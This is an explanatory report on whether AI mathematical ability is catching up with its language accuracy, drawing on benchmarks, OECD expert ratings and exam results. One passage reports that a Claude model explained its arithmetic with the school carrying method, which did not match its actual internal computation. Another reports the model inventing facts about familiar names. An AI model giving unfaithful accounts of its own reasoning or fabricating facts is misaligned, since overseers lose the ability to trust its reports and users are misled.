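# AI's Mathematical Ability Compared With Its Accuracy in Language: Forecasts and Trend Evidence

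## What is compared, and what catching up would mean

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, including web pages, books and all of Wikipedia. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are language models with further training. By 2020 the best language models matched people on several standard reading tests, but did little better than chance on multiple-choice questions in elementary mathematics. Forecasters disagreed about whether and when the models' mathematics would catch up with their language. Their forecasts are hard to compare without knowing which mathematics, which language skill and which measure of the gap they had in mind.

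In December 2026 AI systems are proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, including the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with Claude in November, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. They still get easy questions wrong. In a Google DeepMind test of simple arithmetic, reading and logic, the best model answered correctly on every repeated attempt for only 92.4% of question families, Rojas reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (2026).

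### Why fluency and arithmetic can differ

Training of this kind rewards a good guess at the next word. A guess is often good enough in prose, where a sentence about the weather can continue in many acceptable ways. But the sum of two seven-digit numbers has only one correct answer, and that exact pair of numbers has probably never occurred in the training text.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, correctly completed the rule for the order of operations, from parentheses down to subtraction, when given its opening words. But when prompted with (1 + 1) × 2, it wrote 3. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues speculated that such a model picks up declarative knowledge (statements about things) more readily than procedural knowledge (how to carry something out).

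A model's arithmetic score also depends on how software splits numbers into tokens, the short strings that make up the model's vocabulary. In GPT-3's vocabulary, a number like 710 could have its own token while 711 had none. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left, so 8302080 became 830, 208 and 0, which do not line up with the thousands and millions. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) gave the March 2023 versions of both models additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, once plain and once with commas, which forced the grouping to run from the right. With commas, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators, such as a # sign, worked about as well, so familiarity with commas does not explain the gain. When the sum had more digits than either number, GPT-3.5 without separators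 got only 8.25% right, and nearly every wrong answer had its first three digits right and its fourth digit wrong. Both models are long out of date, but the result still matters for reading old scores, because GPT-3.5's accuracy changed by more than 20 points with no change to the model.

Text prediction can produce correct arithmetic, though by an unusual method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. It found two parallel computations, one that roughly estimated the sum and another that determined its exact last digit, which then combined to give 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one.

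Longer problems are also harder because errors accumulate. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) described this weakness in the models of its day, which had no means of correcting a wrong step and rarely recovered from one. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets a solution of T steps right with probability p^T. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) applies this relation to benchmark accuracy, with tokens as the steps. At p = 0.95, the model gets a two-step problem right 90% of the time and an eight-step problem 66% of the time. Raising p to 0.99 increases the eight-step figure to 92%, so a small gain in accuracy per step can look like a large gain in mathematical ability.

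### Four kinds of mathematics

Arithmetic is calculation with given numbers, such as the additions above. A pocket calculator does it perfectly, and a language model that can use one can do the same.

Numeracy means using numbers and simple mathematics in everyday texts, tables and pictures. The arithmetic is usually easy. The hard part is finding the right figures and applying the right rule to them, as when filling out a tax form. In a New York Times test that Futurism's *Using AI to Do Your Taxes Is Likely to Backfire Spectacularly* described in March 2026, four leading chatbots miscalculated the tax owed by more than $2,000 on average. They improved only after the testers specified where each piece of information belonged. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

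Competition problems are short puzzles with a single definite answer, written for gifted teenagers. They call for a trick or an insight more than for long calculation, and they have supplied most of the well-known math benchmarks. (A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems.)

In proof and research mathematics, the product is an argument, and experts or proof-checking software must verify every step because there is no answer key. In June 2026, the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in the second round of a test named First Proof, as Howlett reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026). The proofs of that autumn surpassed this result.

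For people, these four are roughly in order of difficulty, and someone who can do research can do a tax return. Models don't necessarily master them in the same order. In 2020 tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-3 scored 35.0% on college mathematics and 29.9% on elementary mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that today's models may similarly solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A forecast that "AI will match humans at math" can therefore come true for one kind of mathematics years before another.

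### Three kinds of language accuracy

Natural-language accuracy, meaning how often a system is right on tasks in ordinary language, also has parts that can move separately.

Reading is the ability to answer questions about a text the system is given. Models reached human level in reading early. Within a year of the 2018 release of GLUE, a set of language tasks, the top models had passed the human score. They passed the human score on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, about as quickly.

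A model has to answer general-knowledge questions from what it learned in training, since the questions include no passage to consult. School and professional examinations test this knowledge, along with some reasoning.

Factual reliability is how often a system's statements are true, and whether it declines to answer when it has no good answer. Examination scores capture this poorly. A multiple-choice test normally has no option for "I don't know", so a confident wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. GPT-3 answered that human body cells contain 23 chromosomes, and assigned that answer a probability of 97.5%. The right number is 46, in 23 pairs. Anthropic traced one source of such errors in Claude. By default, the model declined to answer, but a signal for familiar names switched that default off. If the signal fired for a name that the model recognized but had no information about,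 the model made facts up.

### MATH, GSM8K and MMLU

Much of the evidence on the gap comes from three benchmarks. Their accuracy scores (the share of questions answered correctly) look alike on a chart, but the tests are quite different.

MATH contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 5,000 for testing and the rest for training. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) sorts them into seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must count the different pairs he can pick. One pair is all yellow and six pairs have two different colors, so the answer is 7. The model writes its answer freely inside a marked box, and a program compares it with the correct one, accepting equivalent forms such as 0.5 for 1/2.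 Blind guessing earns almost nothing. The models tested in 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%.

GSM8K, from the OpenAI paper by Cobbe and colleagues, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, about 1,000 of them reserved for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. For example, if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, there are 4 × 24 = 96 cookies, and each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6. Only the final number is scored, so a flawed solution that reaches the right number counts as correct. Cobbe and colleagues attributed much of the difficulty to interpreting the question properly, so GSM8K is partly a test of reading.

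MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), introduced in a 2020 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, consists of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including US foreign policy and professional medicine. One sample question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, with the choices 75, 76, 22 and 23 (the answer is 76). Another, from professional law, concerns a salesman who ignores a warning sign and is injured by an explosive charge buried in a driveway. The testers count whichever letter, A, B, C or D, the model gives the highest probability as its answer.

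Random guessing among four options yields 25%, and three of the four sizes of GPT-3 scored about that. The standard correction for guessing assumes that a model either has the answer or guesses at random among k options. The share of questions it can answer without guessing is then (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), where p is its accuracy. The largest GPT-3 scored 43.9%, or about 25% after the correction.

MMLU is often used to represent language ability in comparisons with MATH, but it also tests mathematics. Five of its 57 subjects are mathematics or statistics: abstract algebra, college mathematics, elementary mathematics, high-school mathematics and high-school statistics. Physics, chemistry, accounting and econometrics also require calculation. If every subject counted equally, a model that went from random guessing to perfect scores in the five mathematics and statistics subjects alone would gain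 6.6 points overall, which would look like progress in language on a chart. Subjects that require calculation also lowered early scores, since nine of GPT-3's ten worst subjects were heavy on mathematics or calculation. Comparing the overall MMLU score with a math score therefore understates the gap whenever mathematics lags. Using only the verbal subjects would give a cleaner comparison.

### Four ways to measure the gap

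Let L be a system's accuracy on a language test and M its accuracy on a math test.

The gap in points, L − M, is the figure most people read off a chart, and mathematics has caught up when the gap reaches zero. But the meaning of a point depends on how high accuracy already is. *Diverse Imagenet Models Transfer Better* (2022) notes that in image recognition, one extra point means something different at 50% than at 99%, where it removes every remaining error.

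The gap in log-odds deals with this by converting each accuracy before subtracting:

ln(L / (1 − L)) − ln(M / (1 − M))

The fraction inside each logarithm is the odds, or right answers per wrong answer, so 80% accuracy becomes odds of 4. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, whatever the system's starting accuracy. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) uses this distance to measure progress in AI and calls it natural for numbers restricted to the range from 0 to 1.

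Human-referenced parity compares the system's position among human test-takers on each test, rather than its scores. If F(L) is the share of people who score below the system on the language test and G(M) is the share who score below it on the math test, the gap is F(L) − G(M), and parity means a gap of zero. Often only a human average is available, and then we can only check whether the system has reached the average on each test.

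The time lag is the number of years by which mathematics trails language in reaching a given human mark, such as the average adult. If the best system first reaches that mark in language at date t(L) and in mathematics at date t(M), the lag is t(M) − t(L), which is negative if mathematics got there first. When only one of these dates has passed, the time since then gives the lag's minimum size, and the other date has to come from a forecast.

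These measures can give very different answers for the same scores. In an invented example, one model scores 80% in reading and 40% in math, and its successor scores 90% and 60%. Measured in percentage points, math has partly caught up, because the gap falls from 40 to 30. Measured in log-odds, it has not caught up at all. The odds rise from 4 to 9 in reading and from 2/3 to 3/2 in math, both by a factor of 2.25, so reading's odds are still six times those of math and the gap in log-odds stays at ln 6, or 1.79. If people average 90% on the reading test and 60% on the math test, math has fully caught up relative to human performance. The earlier model was 10 points below the human average in reading and 20 points below in math, and its successor matches the average on both.

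Other human averages would give different results. If people averaged 75% in reading and 70% in math, the successor would be above the human average in reading and below it in math. If they averaged 80% in reading and 60% in math, and the two models dated from 2023 and 2025, AI would have reached the human average in reading by 2023 and in math in 2025, a lag of about two years.

Continuing the invented series at the same pace, with the odds on both tests growing 2.25-fold in each generation, brings out a trap:

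| Model | Reading | Math | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80.0% | 40.0% | 40.0 | 1.79 |
| Second | 90.0% | 60.0% | 30.0 | 1.79 |
| Third | 95.3% | 77.1% | 18.2 | 1.79 |
| Fourth | 97.9% | 88.4% | 9.5 | 1.79 |

The gap in percentage points shrinks by three quarters even though math never improves faster than reading in log-odds. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* argues more generally that scores on a fixed benchmark converge near 100% even when the difference in computing power between two systems keeps growing. If we extend the invented series back to earlier models, the gap in points first widens and then narrows, so someone who saw only the early models could conclude that math was falling behind permanently.

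Log-odds also have faults. They are infinite at 0% and 100%, so *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing benchmark scores, clips results slightly away from both ends before converting them. Near 100%, a few questions can also change the log-odds a lot. On a test of 1,000 questions, going from 990 to 995 correct adds as much log-odds as going from 500 to about 668, and a few faulty questions can hide such a gain or create a false one. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that under 2% of GSM8K problems are badly flawed, which matters little for scores near the middle of the scale but a lot for scores around 98%.

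A human-referenced measure depends on which people are used for comparison. OpenAI's 2021 system scored 55% on a set of grade-school problems, almost level with the 60% scored by nine- to twelve-year-olds, according to an October 2026 article in Mint. But it was far below the standard set by Cobbe and colleagues, who thought a bright middle-school student should solve every GSM8K problem. For MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university students 20 problems to solve in one hour without a calculator. The lowest score was 40%, from a student who disliked mathematics, and the highest was 90%, from a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist who made only arithmetic slips. A reader commenting on Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* suspected that the time limit, more than the difficulty, explained the lower scores. On MMLU, non-specialists recruited online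 scored 34.5%, while the expert score of about 89.8% is an estimate based on high-scoring candidates' results, with educated guesses where no results existed. In 2020, GPT-3 was already ahead of the non-specialists on MMLU but far behind the estimated expert score.

### What a sound trend needs

The two tests should be comparable in format and difficulty. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU and 5.2% on MATH, both with a few worked examples in the prompt, a gap of 38.7 points. Correcting the MMLU score for guessing cuts the gap to about 20 points, so nearly half of it came from MMLU's multiple-choice format. Difficulty is harder to adjust for. Many early language benchmarks tested abilities that almost every child has, while MATH tests what talented teenagers train for, so a wide gap between them partly reflects the difference in difficulty.

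Test conditions have to match as well, above all the tools and the number of attempts, because otherwise a trend line can rise even if the models haven't improved. Cobbe and colleagues let their models use a calculator on GSM8K, which removes one source of error. They also found that a mid-sized model solved 20.6% of the problems when trained to write out its steps, against 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. In the DeepMind test that Rojas described, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100% when one success among repeated tries was enough, but the best of them scored 92.4% when every try had to succeed. The software around a model can also change its score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar puzzle environments, with OpenAI's own supporting software and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard set-up, according to Live Science's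 *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

The questions must be new to the system. MATH draws on contests whose problems are on the web, and students collected the MMLU questions from free online sources, so either set can end up in training data. This contamination can inflate the language score as easily as the math score. Human writers composed GSM8K's problems for the benchmark, so they were new at first, but they have been public since 2021.

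Scores must be below the benchmark's ceiling, the level near the top above which it can no longer tell systems apart. By January 2026, models exceeded 90% on MMLU. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, give this as a reason for building a harder test. Once the language score can't rise further, any gain in math narrows the gap in points, whether or not language ability is still improving.

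Finally, estimating a trend requires scores from several generations of models, because progress comes in jumps. According to Planned Obsolescence, the best published score on MATH stayed at about 7% from early 2021 until the end of June 2022, when a single paper raised it to 50%. A line through the previous year's scores would have been almost flat, while a line through the scores just before and after that paper would have reached 100% within months.

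## Expert ratings of AI on literacy and numeracy tests

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has twice asked computer scientists which questions on an adult literacy and numeracy test AI could answer. Its report *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) compares the first round, from 2016, with the second, from 2021 and 2022. Both rounds used the same test, so the results should show a trend for each skill. The experts thought AI could answer 55% of the literacy questions in 2016 and 80% in 2021. For numeracy, the figure fell from about 80% to 66%, which is hard to believe. Experts in both rounds also forecast how AI would do in 2026.

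### The test and the panels

The test is the Survey of Adult Skills, usually called PIAAC after the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies, which runs it. About 250,000 adults in 39 countries and economies took it between 2011 and 2018. The literacy questions require finding or inferring information in texts such as job postings, web pages and emails. The numeracy questions cover topics such as budgets and travel costs, and often present the figures in a picture, graph, table or map. The OECD sorts both questions and people into levels of difficulty. A person at a given level gets about two thirds of that level's questions right. Most of the 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions are at Levels 2 and 3. Only 12 literacy and six numeracy questions are at Level 4 or above.

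In 2016, 11 computer scientists met for two days and rated each question Yes, No or Maybe. *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (Elliott, 2017) explains that the exercise focused on techniques that researchers had demonstrated but few workplaces used yet.

Six of the 11 experts returned in 2021, along with five newcomers. This time they used a five-point scale, from 0% ("No, AI cannot do it") through 50% ("Maybe") to 100% ("Yes, AI can do it"), with a separate "Don't know" option. They filled in an online survey, discussed the results in a four-hour meeting ten days later, and could then change their ratings, though none did. They disagreed so much about numeracy that the OECD recruited four specialists in AI's mathematical reasoning, who rated the numeracy questions in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. One of the four was Dan Hendrycks, lead author of the papers that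 introduced MMLU and MATH. The "2021" numeracy results combine the ratings of all 15 experts.

No AI system took the test in either round. The experts rated what a research team could achieve with one year and $1 million to adapt existing techniques to PIAAC. Such a team could add a calculator to its system or train it on thousands of similar charts. GPT-3 had no such help, so its near-chance score on elementary mathematics a year earlier is compatible with a numeracy rating of 66%.

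To combine the 2021 ratings, the OECD counted ratings of 0% and 25% as No and 75% and 100% as Yes, and left out the Maybes and Don't knows. A question counted as solvable if more than half of the remaining experts said Yes. The headline score is the share of questions rated solvable, excluding those without a majority either way. By this rule, AI could solve 43 of 54 literacy questions and 35 of 53 numeracy questions.

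The rule makes close votes look decisive. If 11 experts split six to five in AI's favor on every question, AI's score would be 100%. If one expert switched sides on every question, the score would drop to zero, although the share of Yes votes would fall only from 55% to 45%. Elliott's original study averaged the ratings instead, and the OECD recalculated the 2016 results under the majority rule so that both rounds would use the same method. Averaging also gives a fall in numeracy, but a smaller one on the harder questions.

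### Literacy up, numeracy down

| | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI, according to the 2016 panel | 55% | about 80% |
| AI, according to the 2021 panel | 80% | 66% |
| Average adult | 50% | 57% |
| Level 2 adult | 41% | 52% |
| Level 3 adult | 67% | 74% |
| Level 4 adult | 86% | 90% |

In 2016 the experts rated AI about 25 points higher in numeracy than in literacy. In 2021 they rated it 14 points higher in literacy. AI's standing relative to Level 3 adults also reversed. In 2016 its rating was above their score in numeracy but below it in literacy, and by 2021 it was above their score in literacy but below it in numeracy. The comparison with adults is loose because the AI figures count questions that most experts thought AI could solve, while the adult figures are average chances of answering correctly.

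The literacy gain was largest on the hardest questions (Level 4 and above), where AI's score rose from 20% to about 70%. The OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* attributes the gain to the large language models that appeared from 2018 on, such as Google's BERT and OpenAI's first GPT. The statistical evidence for the gain is weaker than its size suggests. The OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021* compares the experts' average ratings in the two rounds and reports a p-value of 0.08, which it calls significant, though the usual cutoff is 0.05. The ratings from the six experts who took part in both rounds are better evidence, because five of the six raised their literacy ratings. When only these six experts' majority votes are counted, AI's literacy score rose from 48% to 85%.

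In 2016 the experts rated AI higher on numeracy than on literacy, although language models later turned out to be much worse at mathematics than at reading. The experts weren't rating language models, and an ordinary computer program can easily solve a question once someone has turned it into a formula. The difficult part is getting from a picture or a paragraph to the formula, and few researchers had worked on that for questions like PIAAC's. The OECD thinks the 2016 panel may have overestimated AI's numeracy because it had so little research to go on. About half of the numeracy questions drew three or more uncertain answers in 2016, compared with 18% in 2021.

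In 2021 the experts also thought AI would do slightly worse on the easiest numeracy questions (67%) than on those one level up (75%). A Level 2 adult gets 89% of the easiest ones right. One numeracy question asks how many bottles are in a picture of packaged bottles. Most adults find it easy, but the experts gave AI its lowest rating on it because the packaging hides much of each bottle, which makes it hard for a machine to see what to count, even though the counting itself is easy.

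### Why the numeracy fall is probably an artifact

The experts rated what a team could build with existing techniques. Since any technique that existed in 2016 still existed in 2021, AI's numeracy by this definition is very unlikely to have fallen. Either the 2016 panel rated it too high, the 2021 panel rated it too low, or the two panels were answering different questions.

Ratings from the six experts who took part in both rounds help to tell these possibilities apart. The table shows the average of each expert's Yes and No ratings in numeracy, excluding Maybes.

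| Expert | 2016 | 2021 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ken Forbus | 51% | 98% | +47 |
| Art Graesser | 21% | 59% | +38 |
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% | +29 |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% | +7 |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% | −3 |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% | −68 |

Four of the six experts raised their numeracy ratings, and Hobbs's was already near the top. Rus first thought that AI could answer most of the questions, but later thought it could answer almost none. He explained that in 2021 he had imagined a more general system, one that would handle such tasks as flexibly as a person does. He lowered his literacy ratings for the same reason, and said that his view of the technology had not become more negative. The average rose from 58% to 67% for all six experts, and from 56% to 80% without Rus. Because the six experts' ratings moved in different directions, they can't establish a trend statistically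 (p = 0.65), but they don't support a fall.

The majority votes of these six experts give a similar result. Between 2016 and 2021, AI's numeracy score rose from around 70% to 86% on questions at Level 2 and below, from 54% to 93% at Level 3, and from 20% to 60% at Level 4 and above. Weighting each level by its number of questions gives a rough total of 59% in 2016 and 86% in 2021, compared with 48% and 85% for literacy. Numeracy was therefore ahead by about 11 points in 2016, and the two skills were nearly equal in 2021. This suggests that literacy's 14-point lead in the full panel's ratings depends on who was on the panel.

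The changes in membership made a lower numeracy score more likely. Davis, Graesser and Forbus, the three most skeptical members in 2016, stayed, so all five experts who left had been more optimistic. In 2021, five experts gave numeracy ratings that averaged between 0% and 20%, and four of them were new. The specialists did not cause the fall, since their votes produced scores close to those of the other 11 experts.

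A second cause, evident from the experts' discussions, was disagreement about how general the imagined system had to be. One question shows a salesperson's travel log, and the solver has to calculate her reimbursement for her last trip by multiplying the miles by a rate and adding a fixed daily amount. Some experts rated this question high because they thought developers could train a question-answering system on similar tables until it got the answer right. Others agreed that this one question was solvable, but rated it low because they doubted that a single system could also handle the maps, graphs and pictures in the rest of the test. Both groups thought that a collection of narrow systems could pass the test and that general mathematical ability was still out of reach.

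The same dispute came up in literacy. Some experts thought it would be enough for the system to match the wording of a question to a passage, while others expected it to understand the text. Optimists said a budget above $10 million would produce a system that mastered the literacy test, and pessimists replied that money was not the obstacle. The dispute affected the literacy ratings less because the literacy questions are more alike and researchers already had reading benchmarks that resembled them.

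To remove the ambiguity, the OECD gave the four specialists a fuller description of the test with nine sample questions, and asked them to describe one system that could answer every question. They found the task clear but still gave very different ratings, this time because they treated the year of preparation differently. Three expected a team to succeed within the year because mathematical AI was improving so fast. The fourth rated the techniques that already existed, but agreed that AI would probably be able to pass the test within a year.

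It is unclear how much AI's numeracy improved between 2016 and 2021. The full panels' votes show a fall of 14 points, while the returning experts' votes show a rise of roughly 27. In discussion, the experts suggested that little had changed, because few researchers had been working on such questions. A fall is the least plausible of the three.

### Ratings as evidence

Expert ratings have a clear advantage over benchmarks because they don't need a working system. No one had built an AI system to take PIAAC in 2016, but Elliott could still get an estimate of how AI would do on the test, which had results for a quarter of a million people. The 2021 survey also required a written explanation of every rating. Without these explanations, one senior researcher's average rating of 2% would have looked like a judgment about the state of AI, but it reflected how the researcher interpreted the question.

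The method's main weakness is that nobody checked the ratings against a real system, so there is no way to tell whether these experts tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. The panels were also small. The OECD borrowed from the Delphi method, in which experts rate independently, see the group's ratings, and rate again until they converge. None of the 11 experts changed a rating after the discussion, so the ratings did not converge.

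Tests designed for people leave out abilities that nearly everyone has, such as recognizing a half-hidden bottle, and use a few questions to represent a broad skill. A person who can work out one travel claim can usually work out others, but an AI system tuned to PIAAC might not be able to. Some experts therefore objected that even a perfect score would not demonstrate general numeracy.

The literacy result is still fairly robust. The OECD tried three ways of counting the votes, which gave scores between 80% and 83%. On average, 78% of the experts who voted Yes or No agreed with the majority, and the experts reached a two-thirds majority on 48 of the 57 questions.

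In numeracy, the experts reached a two-thirds majority on only 18 of the 56 questions, or on three if less confident votes are given less weight. There were about 13 valid votes per question, and the average majority was 62%, or eight votes to five, so a typical result would have been reversed if two experts had changed their minds.

### The forecasts for 2026

In 2016, three of the 11 experts, Davis, Forbus and Graesser, also rated what AI would be able to do in 2026. By their majority votes, it would solve 91% of literacy questions at Level 3 and 80% at Level 4 and above. It would solve 86% of numeracy questions at Level 3 but only 40% at Level 4 and above.

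The 40% figure is weak evidence that experts in general expected mathematics to stay far behind. The three experts who gave it were the panel's greatest skeptics about numeracy. The full panel thought AI could already solve about 75% of the hardest numeracy questions in 2016, which is more than these three expected for 2026. There are also only five questions at that level, so 40% means two of them.

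In the second round, all 11 experts made forecasts for 2026, and a majority expected AI to be able to solve every question in both literacy and numeracy. The four specialists each gave one overall forecast for numeracy, which also came to 100%. The OECD had shortened the horizon to five years partly because researchers are used to predicting three to five years ahead in grant applications.

A forecast of 100% under the majority rule means that, for each question, more than half of the experts with an opinion expected AI to solve it. It doesn't mean that all of them did, or that they expected a system never to make mistakes. The later forecasts have both skills reaching the test's maximum score, so they imply a gap of zero in 2026, but not that AI would be equally good at language and mathematics beyond PIAAC.

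### Do the reasons hold up?

The experts gave four main reasons for expecting so much progress in numeracy: more research and investment, new benchmarks, language models tuned for mathematics, and systems that could process images along with text.

The 11 experts thought PIAAC's numeracy questions were no harder for AI than its literacy questions, and that AI lagged on numeracy because few researchers or companies had found those questions worth working on. If so, more investment should bring quick gains. The sudden jump in the best MATH score in mid-2022, between the two sets of forecasts, fits this explanation, though we can't tell how much of it was due to money and how much to better methods.

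The new benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, gave researchers problems to train on and a common way to compare results. This was a good reason to expect progress in mathematics, but a weaker reason to expect a perfect score on PIAAC. GSM8K questions are written word problems that already supply the numbers, while PIAAC questions often require the solver to find the numbers in a graph or table first, which the experts had identified as the hard step.

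The specialists had stronger evidence than the original 11 that models tuned for mathematics would work well. By September 2022, they could cite Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on quantitative problems. The 11 had made their forecasts around December 2021, when they could only guess that such models would work well, though they were right about the direction of research.

Image processing mattered most for PIAAC itself. In 2021 the experts agreed that charts were still difficult for AI. They split evenly on several questions with graphs, including a literacy question that asks the reader to find two countries on a bar chart with values in a given range. Leading chatbots can now process photographs and charts. But chatbots can still pick the wrong figures from a document, as their errors in the March 2026 tax test showed. A tax return is much longer than a PIAAC question,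 so those errors don't show that the same chatbots would have failed PIAAC.

All four reasons have held up well enough to make a high PIAAC score likely. But there is no well-known run of a current model on the full set of PIAAC questions, so the experts' forecast has not been checked directly. The nearest evidence comes from PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds, on which GPT models have done well. Even a model with a 99% chance of answering each question correctly would get a perfect score on the 56 numeracy questions only 57% of the time, assuming its errors were independent.

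A direct check would be useful because the questions are probably not widely available, since Elliott thanks two colleagues for providing them to the 2016 panel. If they have stayed off the web, they are less likely than those in MATH or MMLU to be in training data.

### The OECD's later indicators

The OECD has since moved to a broader way of rating AI. In June 2025 it published trial versions of nine AI Capability Indicators, each with a scale from level 1 (problems AI has already solved) to level 5 (performance equal to the full human ability). About 30 experts helped link benchmark results to the levels, and used their own judgment where no good benchmark existed. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* now treats tests like PIAAC mainly as inspiration for new tests designed for AI.

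The OECD's nine scales cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation, and robotic intelligence. None is for numeracy or mathematics, and the closest is problem solving. According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, language models reached level 3 in language but only level 1 in problem solving, because they made things up and failed when problems changed slightly. Older AI programs that follow explicit rules reached level 2 in problem solving.

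The language and problem-solving scales have no common unit, so the two-level difference between them does not show whether AI is much better at language. Problem solving also covers much more than mathematics. The standard is stricter than in the PIAAC studies, because a system has to perform reliably to earn a level, whereas the PIAAC experts only had to believe that a team could build a system that worked.

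The ratings are also too old to test the forecasts for 2026. The OECD finalized them in November 2024 and left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. It planned to rate these models in an early 2026 update.

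## The same exams taken by successive models

An exam that tests both reading and mathematics gives the most direct evidence on the gap between AI's abilities in the two. One organization writes both parts for the same people, so we can compare both of a model's scores with the same human population instead of pairing a language benchmark with an unrelated math benchmark. Testers can also give the same questions to each new model, which the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) lists as an advantage of education tests. Exam scores are based on models' actual answers, unlike the expert ratings of adult literacy and numeracy.

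Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the gap between math and language scores widened in the OECD's published results for its school test but narrowed on two American admission tests, the SAT and the GRE.

### The OECD's PISA runs

PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds, covers reading, mathematics and science. In 2023 the OECD commissioned AI researchers to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PISA questions. The reading and science scores below come from the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*, and the math scores come from its *Putting AI to the test* (2023). The last two columns compare reading with math.

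| Model | Reading | Science | Math | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 73% | 66% | 35% | 38 | 1.61 |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 84% | 40% | 45 | 2.14 |

GPT-3.5's odds of a right answer were about 5 times as high in reading as in math, and GPT-4's were 8.5 times as high, so the gap in odds grew.

The OECD compared the models with students and wrote that AI was "quickly catching up" in mathematics, which is accurate for that comparison. Students answered 51% of the math questions correctly on average, while GPT-3.5 scored 16 points lower and GPT-4 scored 11 points lower. But the gap between math and reading scores was wider for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. Both models already outscored the average student in reading and science.

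A gain of five points in math is only one more right answer in every 20 questions. *ChatGPT and PISA*, by Andreas Schleicher of the OECD's education directorate, reports a larger gain in math, from 28% in March 2022 to 46% in March 2023. ChatGPT didn't exist in March 2022, but the OECD's 2023 volume gives that month as the release date of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, so both accounts probably describe the same two models.

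The scores most likely differ because Schleicher was using an earlier run. The OECD's *ChatGPT, PISA and the Future of Education* (2023) announced an event on March 28, 2023, to present unpublished PISA results for ChatGPT. The paper reporting 35% and 40% came out on July 15, and the researchers could have changed the set of questions, the prompts or the grading in between. Schleicher's science scores of 65% and 85% are each within a point of the later ones, so whatever changed mainly affected math.

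The trend depends on which run is used. If we combine Schleicher's math scores with the published reading scores, the gap shrinks from 45 points to 39 between the earlier model and GPT-4, and barely changes in log-odds (from 1.94 to 1.89). PISA is therefore weak evidence that the gap widened, but much better evidence that it was large, since GPT-4 scored about 40 points lower in math than in reading in early 2023 on either set of figures.

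The PISA runs also allowed a small check on expert ratings. The OECD had asked computer scientists how confident they were that AI could solve PISA science questions, and GPT-3.5 later attempted 16 of the same questions. It solved 12. The experts had been confident about 11 of these and rated the other at 47%. They had also leaned toward success on two of the four it failed, rating them at 55% and 62%. The ratings were fairly accurate, but the science questions are mostly text, so the results don't show whether the experts were equally good at judging AI's numeracy, where they disagreed most.

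### The SAT, GRE and AP exams

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores on dozens of exams, with the corresponding percentile among human test-takers. The SAT is a college admission test with up to 800 points per part. The GRE, for graduate school, has verbal and quantitative parts with up to 170 points each. Advanced Placement (AP) exams test college-level courses taught in high school and are graded from 1 to 5. OpenAI tested GPT-4 both with and without image input.

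| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 without images | GPT-4 with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT reading and writing | 670 (87th) | 710 (93rd) | 710 (93rd) |
| SAT math | 590 (70th) | 690 (89th) | 700 (89th) |
| GRE verbal | 154 (63rd) | 165 (96th) | 169 (99th) |
| GRE quantitative | 147 (25th) | 157 (62nd) | 163 (80th) |
| AP English Language | 2 (14th–44th) | 2 (14th–44th) | 2 (14th–44th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
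| AP Calculus BC | 1 (0–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
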